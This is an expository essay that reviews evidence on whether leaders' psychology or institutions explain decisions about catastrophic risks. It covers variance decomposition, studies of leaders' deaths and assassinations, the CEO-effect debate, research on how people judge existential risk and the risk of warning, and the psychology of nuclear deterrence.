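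The leaders' part depends only on the average risk for each kind of leader across regimes. That average is 2% for the cautious and 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6% for the reckless. Both are 1.8 points from the overall average, so the variance between leaders is 1.8² = 3.24.

The regimes' part works the same way. Constrained regimes have an average risk of 3% and unconstrained ones 11%, so the variance between regimes is

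0.9 × (3 − 3.8)² + 0.1 × (11 − 3.8)² = 5.76.

Together these make 9.00, which leaves 5.76 for the interaction, which arises because the two effects do not simply add up. A reckless leader adds 1.8 points to the average risk and an unconstrained regime adds 7.2. With both, the risk would then be 12.8%, but it is actually 20%.

Now suppose that half of all regimes are unconstrained and everything else stays the same.

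| | 10% of regimes unconstrained | 50% of regimes unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 3.8% | 7% |
| Total variance | 14.76 | 57 |
| Part for leaders | 3.24 (22%) | 25 (44%) |
| Part for regimes | 5.76 (39%) | 16 (28%) |
| Part for interaction | 5.76 (39%) | 16 (28%) |

The leaders' share has doubled and is now well above the regimes' share, but only the number of countries of each kind has changed. A reckless leader is exactly as dangerous as before, and a constitution restrains him exactly as well. The claim that "most of the variance is institutional" would therefore be closer to the truth in one world than in the other, even though leaders and constitutions have the same effects in both.

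The shares are also a poor guide to remedies. In the world where regimes have the larger share, constraining every regime would lower the average risk from 3.8% to 3%. Replacing every reckless leader with a cautious one would lower it to 2%, although leaders have only about half the regimes' share. (Which of these anyone could actually do is another matter.)

A factor that hardly varies, such as an error that every government shares, explains little or no variance, however much it contributes to the outcome. If every leader in the example were reckless, the leaders' share would be zero and the regimes' share 100%. With 10% of regimes unconstrained, the average risk would still fall from 5.6% to 2% if the leaders became cautious. Some of the best-known structural causes hardly vary either. The absence of any authority above states, which Waltz emphasised, is the same for every state, so it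 cannot explain why some fight more than others. A researcher who judges causes by their share of variance therefore has to discount both Waltz's explanation and the psychologist's.

The example is also easier to analyze than real data, because equally many leaders are reckless in both kinds of regime. In reality, reckless people may rise to power more easily where nobody can stop them. Part of the variance could then be attributed to either leaders or regimes, and it would be impossible to tell from the data which was responsible.

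### Lewontin's argument

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, argued that an estimate of how much of the difference between people is inherited describes only one population at one time. The estimate depends on which genes and environments are common in that population, so it cannot be used to predict what would happen if somebody changed the environment. Many readers had taken such estimates as measures of how much genes matter.

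He also doubted that it makes sense to ask about shares when causes work together. If two men lay bricks, one can count the bricks each laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, there is no sensible way to say how much of the wall is due to each. The reckless leader and the weak constitution are like the second pair, because most of the 20% risk exists only because both are present.

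Lewontin's argument has held up well. The sociologist Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, considered several of his observations correct and still under-appreciated three decades later. The philosopher Robert Northcott extended the critique, arguing that analysis of variance is the wrong tool for measuring how strong a cause is. Taylor (2006), in *Supplementary Electronic Materials for Heritability and Heterogeneity*, objects that Lewontin's examples blur the line between effects and measurable factors. For example, a farmer may find that two varieties of wheat give different yields without knowing which genes are responsible.

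Taylor's distinction matters for the dispute about psychology. In a statistical study, a "leader effect" is a difference between outcomes under different leaders. That difference may come from the leaders' temperaments, but also from their ideologies, their friends in the army or the party that put them in office. So even a perfect measurement of the leader effect would not show how much of the outcome is due to psychology.

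A share of variance still shows how much knowing a factor would improve predictions of outcomes in the population studied. In the first invented world, an insurer who could learn only one thing about a country should ask about its regime. A share of variance can also show where present differences lie, which is a reasonable place to start looking for causes. It cannot rank causes by importance for all times and places, or predict the result of changing one of them. For that, researchers need cases in which one factor changed and the rest stayed roughly the same.

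### When a leader dies

Leaders usually lose power for reasons that may also affect their country's fortunes. For example, voters remove them in recessions and officers depose them in crises. If a country's fortunes change after a new leader arrives, the same event may have caused both changes. The economists Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* by studying leaders who died in office of illness or in accidents. The timing of such deaths is close to random, which makes them a *natural experiment*, an event outside the researchers' control that serves the same purpose as a laboratory trial.

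Jones and Olken's records cover 1,108 leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Of these leaders, 105 died in office. After removing assassinations and cases without enough economic data, Jones and Olken had 57 deaths. For each one, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Then they asked whether growth changed more around these deaths than it normally does.

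The variance of the changes in growth after a leader's death was 31% higher than one would expect if leaders made no difference. Growth was as likely to fall as to rise, and the average change was almost exactly zero, but in China growth rose from an average of 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong to 5.9% afterwards. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is a large effect. The statistical evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. On one of their two main tests, a result this strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and on the other about 2%.

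The effect came from autocracies. Among 29 autocrats, a one standard deviation increase in leader quality raised annual growth by 2.1 percentage points, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Even among autocrats, Jones and Olken found strong effects only in countries without political parties. This is an interaction like the one in the invented example, since leaders mattered where little constrained them.

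The result for democracies may have arisen because successive leaders were alike, rather than because they were powerless. Jones and Olken point out that the method can detect leaders' influence only if successive leaders differ. If elections tend to replace one competent moderate with another, growth will stay much the same after a leader dies, even though an incompetent leader might ruin the country. The groups are also small, and under two other classifications of regimes, some of the tests showed effects in democracies too.

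Jones and Olken do not express their result as a share of variance, but their figures allow a rough calculation. Growth in these countries fluctuated with a standard deviation of about 6 points a year. A leader effect of 1.47 points then accounts for

1.47² / (1.47² + 6²) ≈ 6%

of the yearly variance within a country. Over five years, good and bad years partly cancel out while the leader stays the same. If the fluctuations are independent of one another, their variance shrinks to a fifth, and the leader's share of the variance between five-year averages is

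1.47² / (1.47² + 6²/5) ≈ 23%.

So even with the same leaders in the same countries, the share nearly quadruples when the researcher looks at longer periods.

A second natural experiment uses assassination attempts. For *Hit or Miss?*, a 2007 working paper published in 2009, Jones and Olken collected data on 298 attempts to kill national leaders between 1875 and 2004. In 251 of them the assassin fired the gun or set off the bomb, and 59 leaders died. Whether such an attack succeeds is often a matter of luck. In 1939, Hitler escaped a bomb in a Munich beer hall by 13 minutes because bad weather had grounded his plane and he left early to catch a train. Jones and Olken therefore used the leaders who survived as a comparison group for those who died.

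A country was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy after the assassination of an autocrat than after a failed attempt. Later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to follow the legal rules. Killing democratic leaders had no such effects. Because these figures compare successful and failed attempts, some of the difference could come from surviving autocrats cracking down on their opponents, though Jones and Olken think most of it comes from the deaths.

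This result makes it hard to give leaders and institutions separate shares, because the fate of one person changed the institution. If a country becomes a democracy after its dictator is assassinated and then avoids disaster for ten years, a variance decomposition will attribute the outcome to the regime, even though the regime exists partly because the assassination succeeded.

The findings on war were mixed. The success of an assassination attempt made no difference to whether a new war began. Existing small conflicts tended to get worse after a leader's death, and there was weak evidence that large wars ended sooner. The earlier study of natural deaths found no unusual changes in conflict, but Jones and Olken warned that wars may be too rare for their data to reveal an effect.

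### Chief executives and luck

Management scholars have tried to measure the individual's share directly. The *CEO effect* is the part of the variance in companies' performance that is associated with differences between their chief executives, after allowing for the year, the industry and the company. Estimates have most often been near 15%. In 2014 Markus Fitza asked how large the effect would appear if chief executives made no difference. He found an effect of 17.7% in real data. When he replaced every company's profits with random numbers and ran the same analysis, it still attributed 13.3% of the variance to chief executives. He concluded that only 4–5% could clearly be distinguished from chance.

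The random numbers produce an effect because each executive is in office for only a few years. The average of a few random numbers rarely equals the average of the next few, and the method counts the difference as an effect of the executives. These chance differences add up across thousands of executives.

Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, replied that Fitza had used the wrong measure. The standard measure of explained variance never falls when a researcher adds factors, even useless ones. After a common correction for this, the CEO effect was zero in random data and 13.0% in the real data. They then used a multilevel model, which accounts for executives being grouped within companies and companies within industries. It estimated the CEO effect at 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in random data.

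They also found that the result depends heavily on the order in which factors enter the analysis. With the older method, the chief executives' share was 18.0% if they entered last and 52.8% if they entered first. The difference is variance that executives share with their companies, industries and years, which the method attributes to whichever factor enters first. A researcher who enters institutions first, as someone with jackva's expectations might, will attribute less to individuals than one who enters individuals first.

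Quigley and Graffin make the stronger argument about random numbers, but real luck often lasts longer than a year. They concede that they did not deal with events that coincide with one person's time in office. Mary Barra, for example, became head of General Motors shortly before a recall of faulty ignition switches caused by earlier decisions. Quigley and Graffin expect such luck to cancel out over many executives, since it can make an executive look worse as well as better. It does cancel out in the average but not in the variance, because two equally able executives will look different if one inherits a recall and the other a successful product. Luck unrelated to ability therefore inflates the CEO effect. Luck would shrink the effect only if it tended to help weak executives and hurt strong ones. In a rejoinder, *How much do CEOs really matter?*, Fitza (2017) maintains that the effect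 is mostly due to chance, and that more advanced methods do not avoid the problem under realistic assumptions about how chance works.

### Shuffling the leaders

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, developed a test that accounts for longer runs of luck. They keep a country's record as it is and shuffle the order in which its leaders served, keeping each leader's years together. If the real order fits the record no better than the shuffled ones do, there is no evidence that the leaders mattered. This comparison is necessary because leaders can seem to matter even when their order is random. When Berry and Fowler randomly shuffled the terms of American mayors, the mayors still "explained" 61% of the variation in employment across cities and years. Cities differ from one another and may grow or decline for decades, so any label attached to a block of years in one city will seem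 to explain a good deal.

With this test, Berry and Fowler found strong evidence that national leaders affect their economies, and more so in autocracies. American state governors influenced budgets and crime but not general prosperity. Berry and Fowler found no evidence that mayors had similar influence, and little evidence that chief executives did. In their simulations, the test usually missed effects that accounted for 5% of the variance but detected those that accounted for 15% in most settings. Their result for companies is therefore hard to reconcile with Quigley and Graffin's estimate of 22%, but it is compatible with Fitza's 4–5%.

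The test can mislead if a country or company dismisses its leaders after bad years, because results and terms of office will then match even if the leaders did nothing. Berry and Fowler's simulations suggest that this bias is small. They also question the study of deaths in office, because losing a leader unexpectedly may disrupt an economy whoever the leader was. Jones and Olken had tried to exclude this effect by leaving out the first year or more after a death, and their main result largely held. Berry and Fowler used all changes of leader and reached a similar conclusion, so disruption is unlikely to explain the whole result.

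The contrast between autocracies and democracies is less certain. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings estimated each national leader's contribution to growth separately and found that autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to have a statistically significant effect. Growth fluctuates more in autocracies, but they think leaders are not the reason. They also found that few leaders of either kind had a clear effect, and that the growth rate during a leader's time in office is nearly useless as a measure of what that leader contributed. Leaders may therefore matter in general even if we cannot identify which ones did.

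The largest effects appeared in sport. *How Much Do Coaches Matter*, a separate paper by Berry and Fowler, estimates that coaches explain about 20–30% of the variation in a team's success. The share is probably this large because teams in a league play under the same rules, not because coaches are more powerful than presidents. Shared rules can't explain differences between teams, so individuals account for more of them.

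### Shares for catastrophic decisions

None of these studies measures the individual's share in decisions about pandemics, advanced AI or nuclear weapons. Jones and Olken's findings on war come closest, but they are averages over all countries, so a few nuclear-armed rulers under little constraint would barely affect them.

Such a share would be hard to measure even with perfect records, because catastrophes are rare. Researchers can usually see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. In the first invented world, the variance of these yes-or-no outcomes is 0.038 × 0.962, or about 0.0366, while the variance of the underlying risks is only about 0.0015. Leaders, regimes and their interaction would together explain 4% of the variance in what happened. The remaining 96% would be chance, because most countries at 20% risk avoid a catastrophe in any given year. Yet the worst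 combination of leader and regime is ten times as dangerous as the best. Researchers can instead study more frequent events, such as budgets, laws and near-accidents, but they then have to argue that the rare events have the same causes.

The 5–20% of a research programme that jackva would give to psychology and behavioural science was a guess, and does not rest on any of this evidence. The 6% of yearly variance in growth that the deaths in office imply would be weak support for it, because that figure is about economies, includes everything that distinguishes one leader from another, and becomes 23% when the same data are averaged over five years.

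## What has psychology found about judging catastrophic risks, and does it hold for people in power?

Psychologists mostly change one detail of a question or situation, give different versions to different people and compare the answers, rather than trying to divide an outcome among its causes. This gives good evidence about individual judgment, but researchers often assume, without testing it, that those judgments lead to a budget, a law or an order.

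### How bad people think extinction is

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, and those participants then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the original puzzle, thought the second difference was greater, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would end humanity's whole future. Few participants agreed with him at first, but more did when the researchers changed the question.

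| What participants considered | British people who agreed with Parfit | Americans who agreed with Parfit |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or 100% of people die | 23% | 19% |
| 80% or 100% of zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| 80% or 100% of people become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

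The samples were large (1,251 and 855 people), and only the American result for sterility could easily be due to chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and overlook the future. In a separate sample of people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 24 of the 28 who answered the plain version agreed with Parfit. The researchers suggest that this judgment may motivate such people, but the participants came from an effective altruism newsletter and similar groups, where members may have learned the judgment after joining.

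Schubert and colleagues say only that their finding could partly explain why societies spend so little on preventing extinction, and they did not measure spending. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, give a reason to doubt this explanation. Their median American participant thought that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risks and should spend 11%. If public values determined the budget, it would be far larger than people think it is. This is consistent with research cited in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on communicating AI risk, which shows that elites and institutions mainly determine policy on issues the public seldom thinks about.

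The public's stated priorities also depend on how researchers ask about them. Coleman and colleagues found that about 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. When another sample ranked it among eight issues, which is the kind of choice a finance minister has to make, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

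People also do not seem to think the chance of extinction is negligible. The median estimate for this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China, compared with a median of 6% in an earlier survey of 80 specialists. This counts against the idea that people simply underrate the danger, although answers to such questions vary a great deal with their wording. Participants did set a very high bar for action. The median American thought the chance of extinction would have to reach 30% before preventing it became the top priority, and the median Chinese participant thought 40%.

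Coleman and colleagues then tried to lower that bar by first asking some people how likely the death of a city of one million would have to be to become the top priority. This cut the median bar for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but hardly affected how people ranked extinction against other issues. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average priority was 0.54 without the extra question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in *expected value* (multiplying the size of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products) did not change priorities either. In these experiments, changing the beliefs that should govern priorities did not change the priorities, which is poor evidence for the leverage reading, at least for interventions this short.

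### Why people keep quiet

There is better evidence for the reputational risk of warning, Caviola's example in the forum thread. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, which would be wasted if the virus never came. On a seven-point scale, their average willingness to warn was 4.56 if the public would know their names and 5.25 if it would not. Fear of blame clearly reduced willingness to warn, but even participants who would be named leaned towards warning on average.

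In another study, people imagined that they were warning others about a storm. Some read that it had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, others that it had a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths is about the same, but participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when the storm was unlikely. An expert who warns of a 1% risk will probably look wrong, because the disaster probably won't happen.

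The fear seems realistic, because lawyers and judges in the same project considered a warning less justified when the disaster did not happen, even though the warner could not have known that. An official may also stay silent for a good reason, to protect the credibility of the next warning. PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, describes a University of Washington experiment in which false alarms made people less likely to follow later weather warnings. According to Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, scientists have a further reason to hold back, because those who raise new and speculative dangers may face disapproval for holding unconventional views as well as for being doomsayers.

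*Crying wolf* is meant to explain why societies fail to prepare for unlikely disasters. Caviola and colleagues at least partly explain how individual choices combine. Participants were readier to warn when others already had, and in a simulation the boldest experts could set off a cascade of warnings, much as in Granovetter's crowd. But the researchers assured participants in the virus study that decision-makers would take the warning seriously, so the results cannot show whether governments lack warnings or ignore the ones they get.

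### One person and ten thousand

Caviola's other example in the thread was the *many-one effect*. People more often think a sacrifice for society is worthwhile when many people make it than when one person does. *Does One Person Make a Difference?* reports 13 experiments on this with 8,402 participants. For example, people may think that cleaner air justifies the inconvenience if 10,000 people walk to work instead of driving, but not if one person does. This is inconsistent if each walker adds the same benefit and bears the same inconvenience. The proposed explanation is that people compare the benefit with the size of the problem, which makes one walker's contribution seem negligible, but have nothing similar to compare one walker's inconvenience with.

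The effect persisted even when each additional person's sacrifice achieved less than the one before, which makes the first person's sacrifice the most worthwhile. It also appeared when participants made real decisions about how others should spend bonus payments.

The collective decision here is whether a society provides something that needs many contributors. Even flawless reasoning would not have made the ten selfish governments pay for the outbreak network, since each lost money by paying. The many-one effect would also discourage people who do care about the other nine. If the effect carries over to politics, people would probably support a law that binds everyone more readily than they would support acting alone. This is a guess, because the experiments tested how people judge the actions of others.

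### Large numbers

In 1997, psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When a disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000. When it threatened 290,000, the median answer was 100,000. The amount people were willing to spend per life saved fell from about $1,100 to $100 because more people were in danger.

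In *A sorrow shared is a sorrow halved*, participants wanted a milder punishment for an unethical act that hurt several people than for a similar act that hurt one. Bartels and Burnett (2011) describe a similar tendency, which they call "drop-in-the-bucket thinking", to feel less obliged to save a few people when overwhelmingly many are at risk. Vastfjall, Slovic and Mayorga (2014), in *Whoever Saves One Life Saves the World*, found that donors lost motivation when they learned about children they could not help.

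Slovic has used findings of this kind to explain why governments react so weakly to genocide, and others apply them to nuclear war. The experiments show that numbers influence individuals less than they should, but that does not establish why a particular government stayed out of a war. It may also have feared casualties or had an ally on the other side.

It is also uncertain why people seem insensitive to numbers. Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues found that people consider a problem less dangerous after learning how widespread it is. According to Kellogg Insight's *Why Big Problems Can Feel Small* (2025), this happens largely because people expect society to deal with big problems. If so, what looks like numbness is partly a belief about institutions, which may be correct in some countries. Some well-known results in this area have also failed to replicate. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023)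 repeated a study in which people gave more to one named child than to statistical victims, and found no such difference.

Even sensible people may misjudge how to divide money among several dangers. If humanity faces independent risks of 50% and 10%, its chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. Cutting the larger risk by ten points raises that to 54%, while the same cut to the smaller risk raises it only to 50%. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, argue that people handle such problems badly because they compare measures one at a time. They suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each with its effect on the total chance of survival, which an office could do without having to improve anyone's grasp of probability.

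### Dread or social order?

In the 1980s, risk researchers had much the same dispute as the forum thread. Slovic and his colleagues had developed the *psychometric paradigm*, in which people rate many hazards on scales such as how voluntary, familiar or deadly they are, and researchers look for patterns in the ratings. Two qualities explained most of the differences. One was *dread*, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable and could kill many people at once. The other was unfamiliarity, which is high for new hazards with invisible or delayed effects. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, considered nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' ratings followed expected deaths more closely than the public's, which followed dread.

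There may be good reason to dread disasters. In *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013) simulated populations and found that a single disaster can reduce a population more in the long run than the same number of deaths spread over many years. Dread also works against numbness, since people fear a plane crash partly because it kills so many at once. Psychologists can cite numbness when a society neglects a danger and dread when it overreacts, so the two together can explain either response unless someone predicts in advance which will prevail.

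In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people fear what threatens the social order they want to defend, a view known as the *cultural theory of risk*. Egalitarians worry about nuclear power because it gives large companies and remote officials control over something very dangerous. Defenders of hierarchy trust those officials and worry more about crime and disobedience. Individualists mostly fear restrictions on markets. On this view, dread itself needs explaining, and the institutions people belong to explain it.

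The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg doubted that either the psychometric paradigm or cultural theory explained much. Supporters of the psychometric paradigm reported that qualities such as dread explained as much as 80% of the variance in perceived risk. Sjöberg found about 20% when he analysed individuals' ratings. He found that cultural theory explained only 5–10%.

The figures of 80% and 20% are compatible. Suppose differences between hazards contribute 1 unit of variance to people's ratings and personal differences contribute 3. If dread explains 80% of the variance between hazards, it explains 0.8/4 = 20% of the variance in individual ratings. Averaging the ratings of 100 people shrinks the personal part to 0.03, so dread explains 0.8/1.03, or about 78%, of the variance in the averages. The high figure describes which hazards worry the public most, and the low one is lower because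 it also reflects how much people differ about the same hazard.

Cultural theory is about those differences between people, so comparing its 5–10% with the psychometric 20% is a little unfair. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1998) tested both theories on 129 residents of Norwich, in England, and again found that cultural outlook explained far less. But they pointed out that ratings of dread refer directly to the hazard, while questions about equality and authority do not, so someone who calls a hazard dreadful has already partly said that it is risky. The correlations with outlook were very low, although each outlook was associated with worry about the kinds of risk that the theory predicted.

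Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, tried to join the two theories through *cultural cognition*, his name for the tendency to judge evidence about risk in ways that fit the values of one's group. It gives Douglas and Wildavsky's theory a psychological mechanism, because people who disagree with their group about climate change could lose friends, and they gain nothing by being right. In a 2012 study of 1,540 Americans, Kahan and colleagues found that people with more scientific knowledge and numerical skill were no more worried about climate change on average but were more divided, with egalitarians more worried and individualists less. It is doubtful that skill itself causes the divergence, since Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans.

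The *social amplification of risk* framework, which Roger Kasperson, Slovic and others published in 1988, describes how journalists, officials and neighbours pass on signals about a danger after an event, and may strengthen or weaken them on the way. For example, in 1987 people in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine. Four died, but over 100,000 queued for radiation checks, and buyers elsewhere shunned goods from the area. The framework can include both psychology and institutions, but it seldom predicts which dangers people will exaggerate and which they will ignore.

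All these theories explain how people perceive risks, but countries where people have similar perceptions can have very different policies. In a study published in 2000, Slovic and colleagues found that the French considered nuclear power about as risky as Americans did. France nevertheless got roughly three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, while the United States got about a fifth. The French placed more trust in their experts and government, and the French state had more power to build reactors over local objections. Dread may explain why people in both countries worried more about reactors than about cars, but it can't explain why France built so many more reactors for its size.

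### Do officials choose differently?

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences between how political elites and ordinary people respond in experiments. He compared 162 pairs of effects from experiments that researchers had run on both groups. He was testing an objection political scientists often make, that psychologists study students and online volunteers while officials make the important decisions.

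That conclusion concerns the effect of a change, not the level of support. Suppose a report of likely civilian deaths cuts support for a missile strike from 60% to 40% among citizens and from 40% to 20% among ministers. A researcher who surveyed only citizens would overestimate ministers' support but correctly estimate the 20-point drop. Kertzer also examined 43 years of American surveys on foreign policy and found that many differences in opinion between elites and the public reflected elites' demographic makeup rather than their knowledge. Officials differ from the public in education and sex, for example, and those traits are associated with different opinions in the general population too.

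Other studies suggest that officials can be even worse than the public. Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more inclined than other citizens to continue a failing policy after spending money on it, and to prefer whichever option the researchers labelled the status quo. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) found similar errors among staff of the World Bank and Britain's development ministry, who use evidence to advise on policy. These staff also tended to interpret data in line with their political views.

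More recent work on catastrophic risks has included officials. Caviola and colleagues asked 498 elected local policymakers in the United States about warning the public that their town might lose revenue. The policymakers preferred anonymity more when the loss was unlikely but severe, but only by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. A sample of 500 AI researchers worried more about being criticized for warning of an unlikely major risk than for warning of a likely smaller one. The many-one effect appeared among elected policymakers, lawyers and judges, and the experiments on the unilateralist's curse also included professionals. These results show that the biases extend beyond students. But the officials often answered different questions from the public, so the results can't be used to measure the gap between elites and the public.

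Applying these findings to heads of government is a much larger step. In *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, Post, Slovic and McDermott argue that the same mental mechanisms operate in presidents, advisers and the public because they all have human brains. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but it doesn't establish how strong a bias remains after thirty years in politics, and no president took part in their research.

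### What office adds

The best argument against generalising from the public to people in power is that they have more expertise, advice and accountability. Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) gave American military officers and students the same exercise on responding to terrorism, and the officers were considerably more willing to do nothing. Kahan and colleagues (2016) compared 253 judges with 800 members of the public. The judges were as divided along cultural lines as the public about climate change and marijuana, but their values had no detectable effect on how they interpreted a statute, while the public's values did. Professional training seems to have protected the judges' reasoning about law but not about anything else. This is discouraging for decisions on pandemics or advanced AI, because the ministers who make them seldom have training in either.

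Advice has mixed effects. Banuri and colleagues found that discussion may reduce some of the errors they had observed, but the groups in Kertzer's experiments on hawkish biases were as biased as individuals. Elizabeth Saunders, a political scientist who studies American presidents, argues that the effect of advisers depends largely on the leader's own experience. In her view, an experienced president can tell when advisers are wrong or have left something out, while an inexperienced one may rely on them and fail to notice.

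Accountability can make matters better or worse. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments in 1999 and concluded that people think more carefully if they know in advance that they must explain their decision-making process to an audience whose views they do not know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. Most politicians know what their party wants to hear. Christensen and Moynihan found that asking Danish politicians to justify their reading of policy evidence made them rely more on their existing opinions. In *Crying wolf*, people stay silent because they would be held accountable for a false alarm.

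Some agencies have little useful accountability. Johnson (2016) notes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that American regulators often act when a product gives one person a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Yet in 2000, a Department of Energy laboratory started a particle collider after one model had put the chance of creating a dangerous particle, which some people feared could destroy the Earth, at no more than one in 10,000. That limit was later lowered to one in 100,000, and no serious commentator thinks the danger was large. Even so, Johnson argues that agencies judge their own experiments badly, partly because scientists are biased and partly because agencies have an interest in going ahead and courts rarely review the decision. Making the scientists better calibrated would not remove that interest.

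People's answers to a questionnaire may differ from what they do when the choice is real. The finding that people respond differently to gains and losses has replicated well. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated the classic questions with over 4,000 people in 19 countries and got mostly the same pattern, but these choices were still imaginary. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) compared real and imaginary choices directly. Some participants believed that five mice were about to receive a painful electric shock unless they pressed a button to send it to one mouse instead. The shock was secretly fake, and 84% pressed the button. Of those who only imagined the situation, 66% said they would press it. Among participants who faced the real choice, answers to the usual imaginary dilemmas did not predict what they did.

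No ethics committee would allow an equivalent test with a missile or a virus. The pressures missing from an imaginary crisis could strengthen or suppress a bias, and the experiments give little basis for predicting which. Researchers have to look for the answer in records of real decisions, where they can't change one detail at a time.

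## What explains decisions about nuclear weapons?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and the standard explanation involves hardly any psychology. According to *rational deterrence theory*, a government will not attack if it expects the punishment to outweigh the gain. Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, divides the expected punishment into the harm the other side could inflict and the probability that it will. If a conquest is worth 40 units to a government and retaliation would do it 100 units of harm, a 50% chance of retaliation makes the expected punishment 50, so the government does not attack. A nuclear war would do so much harm that even a small chance of one should deter an attack. The theory treats each government as a single actor who calculates correctly, which leaves no role for a president's temper or a quarrel between ministries.

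### Misjudging the other side

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, pointed out that a government acts on how severe and how likely it thinks the punishment is. In the example, a rival that puts the chance of retaliation at 30% expects a punishment of only 30, so it attacks.

Governments also misjudge what the other side would regard as a punishment. Early in the twentieth century, President Theodore Roosevelt warned the factions in a Cuban conflict that he would send troops if anyone raided American property. Each faction thought American troops would help its own side, so both started harassing Americans. In the 1960s, American leaders threatened North Vietnam with a long and very destructive war. They worried about whether the threat was credible, but the real difficulty was that North Vietnam would rather fight such a war than give up reunification.

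Some misperceptions serve an organisation's interests. In the 1930s, British officials overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25, and feared that Germany would destroy London at the start of a war. Jervis doubts that the overestimate was an innocent mistake. The Royal Air Force produced much of the intelligence, and its case for being a separate service rested on the power of bombing. Politicians who wanted to conciliate Hitler could use the figures to argue against war, while their opponents could use them to argue for rearmament. Better training in estimation would probably have achieved little, because the error was useful to almost everyone.

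Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, found it hard to see how misperception alone could start a nuclear war. Both sides know how terrible it would be, and either can back down at the last moment. The danger is much greater if leaders believe war is unavoidable. They then have to choose between striking first and being struck first, and each side's fear that the other is about to attack gives it a reason to attack.

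Another danger is that people take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. Most would rather have $10 for certain than a 20% chance of $55, although the gamble is worth $11 on average. But if they must either lose $10 for certain or accept a 20% chance of losing $55, most gamble. A leader who has just suffered a setback may risk a war to reverse it, and in a crisis both sides may think they are losing. Jervis adds that the same tendency can produce restraint if the leader sees striking as a certain loss, because of the retaliation that would follow, and waiting as the gamble. Predicting the decision therefore requires knowing how the leader sees the choice, which outsiders seldom know.

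Historians cannot easily tell how often misperception causes war. Leaders made many mistakes before both world wars, but Jervis points out that scholars study conflict more than peaceful relations, so nobody knows whether governments at peace understand each other any better. Although he did much to bring psychology into the study of war, he suspected that peaceful relations depend more on routine and constraint than on accurate perception.

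### Rulers whom nobody can refuse

If constraints usually contain leaders' errors, psychology should matter most where constraints are weak. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, makes this argument about *personalist* rulers, who hold power themselves rather than through a party or other institution. Many of the leaders of new nuclear powers, she writes, are of this kind. She discusses four biases:

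- **Overconfidence** is being more certain than one's accuracy justifies.
- **The planning fallacy** is underestimating how long a project will take and what it will cost.
- **The illusion of validity** is trusting a prediction because it fits a coherent story.
- **The prominence effect** is letting the value that is easiest to defend, such as protecting one's own citizens, override all others.

McDermott thinks that everyone has these biases, but that personalist rulers choose advisers for loyalty and so hear fewer objections. They may also have risen to power by taking risks that paid off, which teaches them to trust their instincts. Her main example is Vladimir Putin, who expected to win his war in Ukraine in three days.

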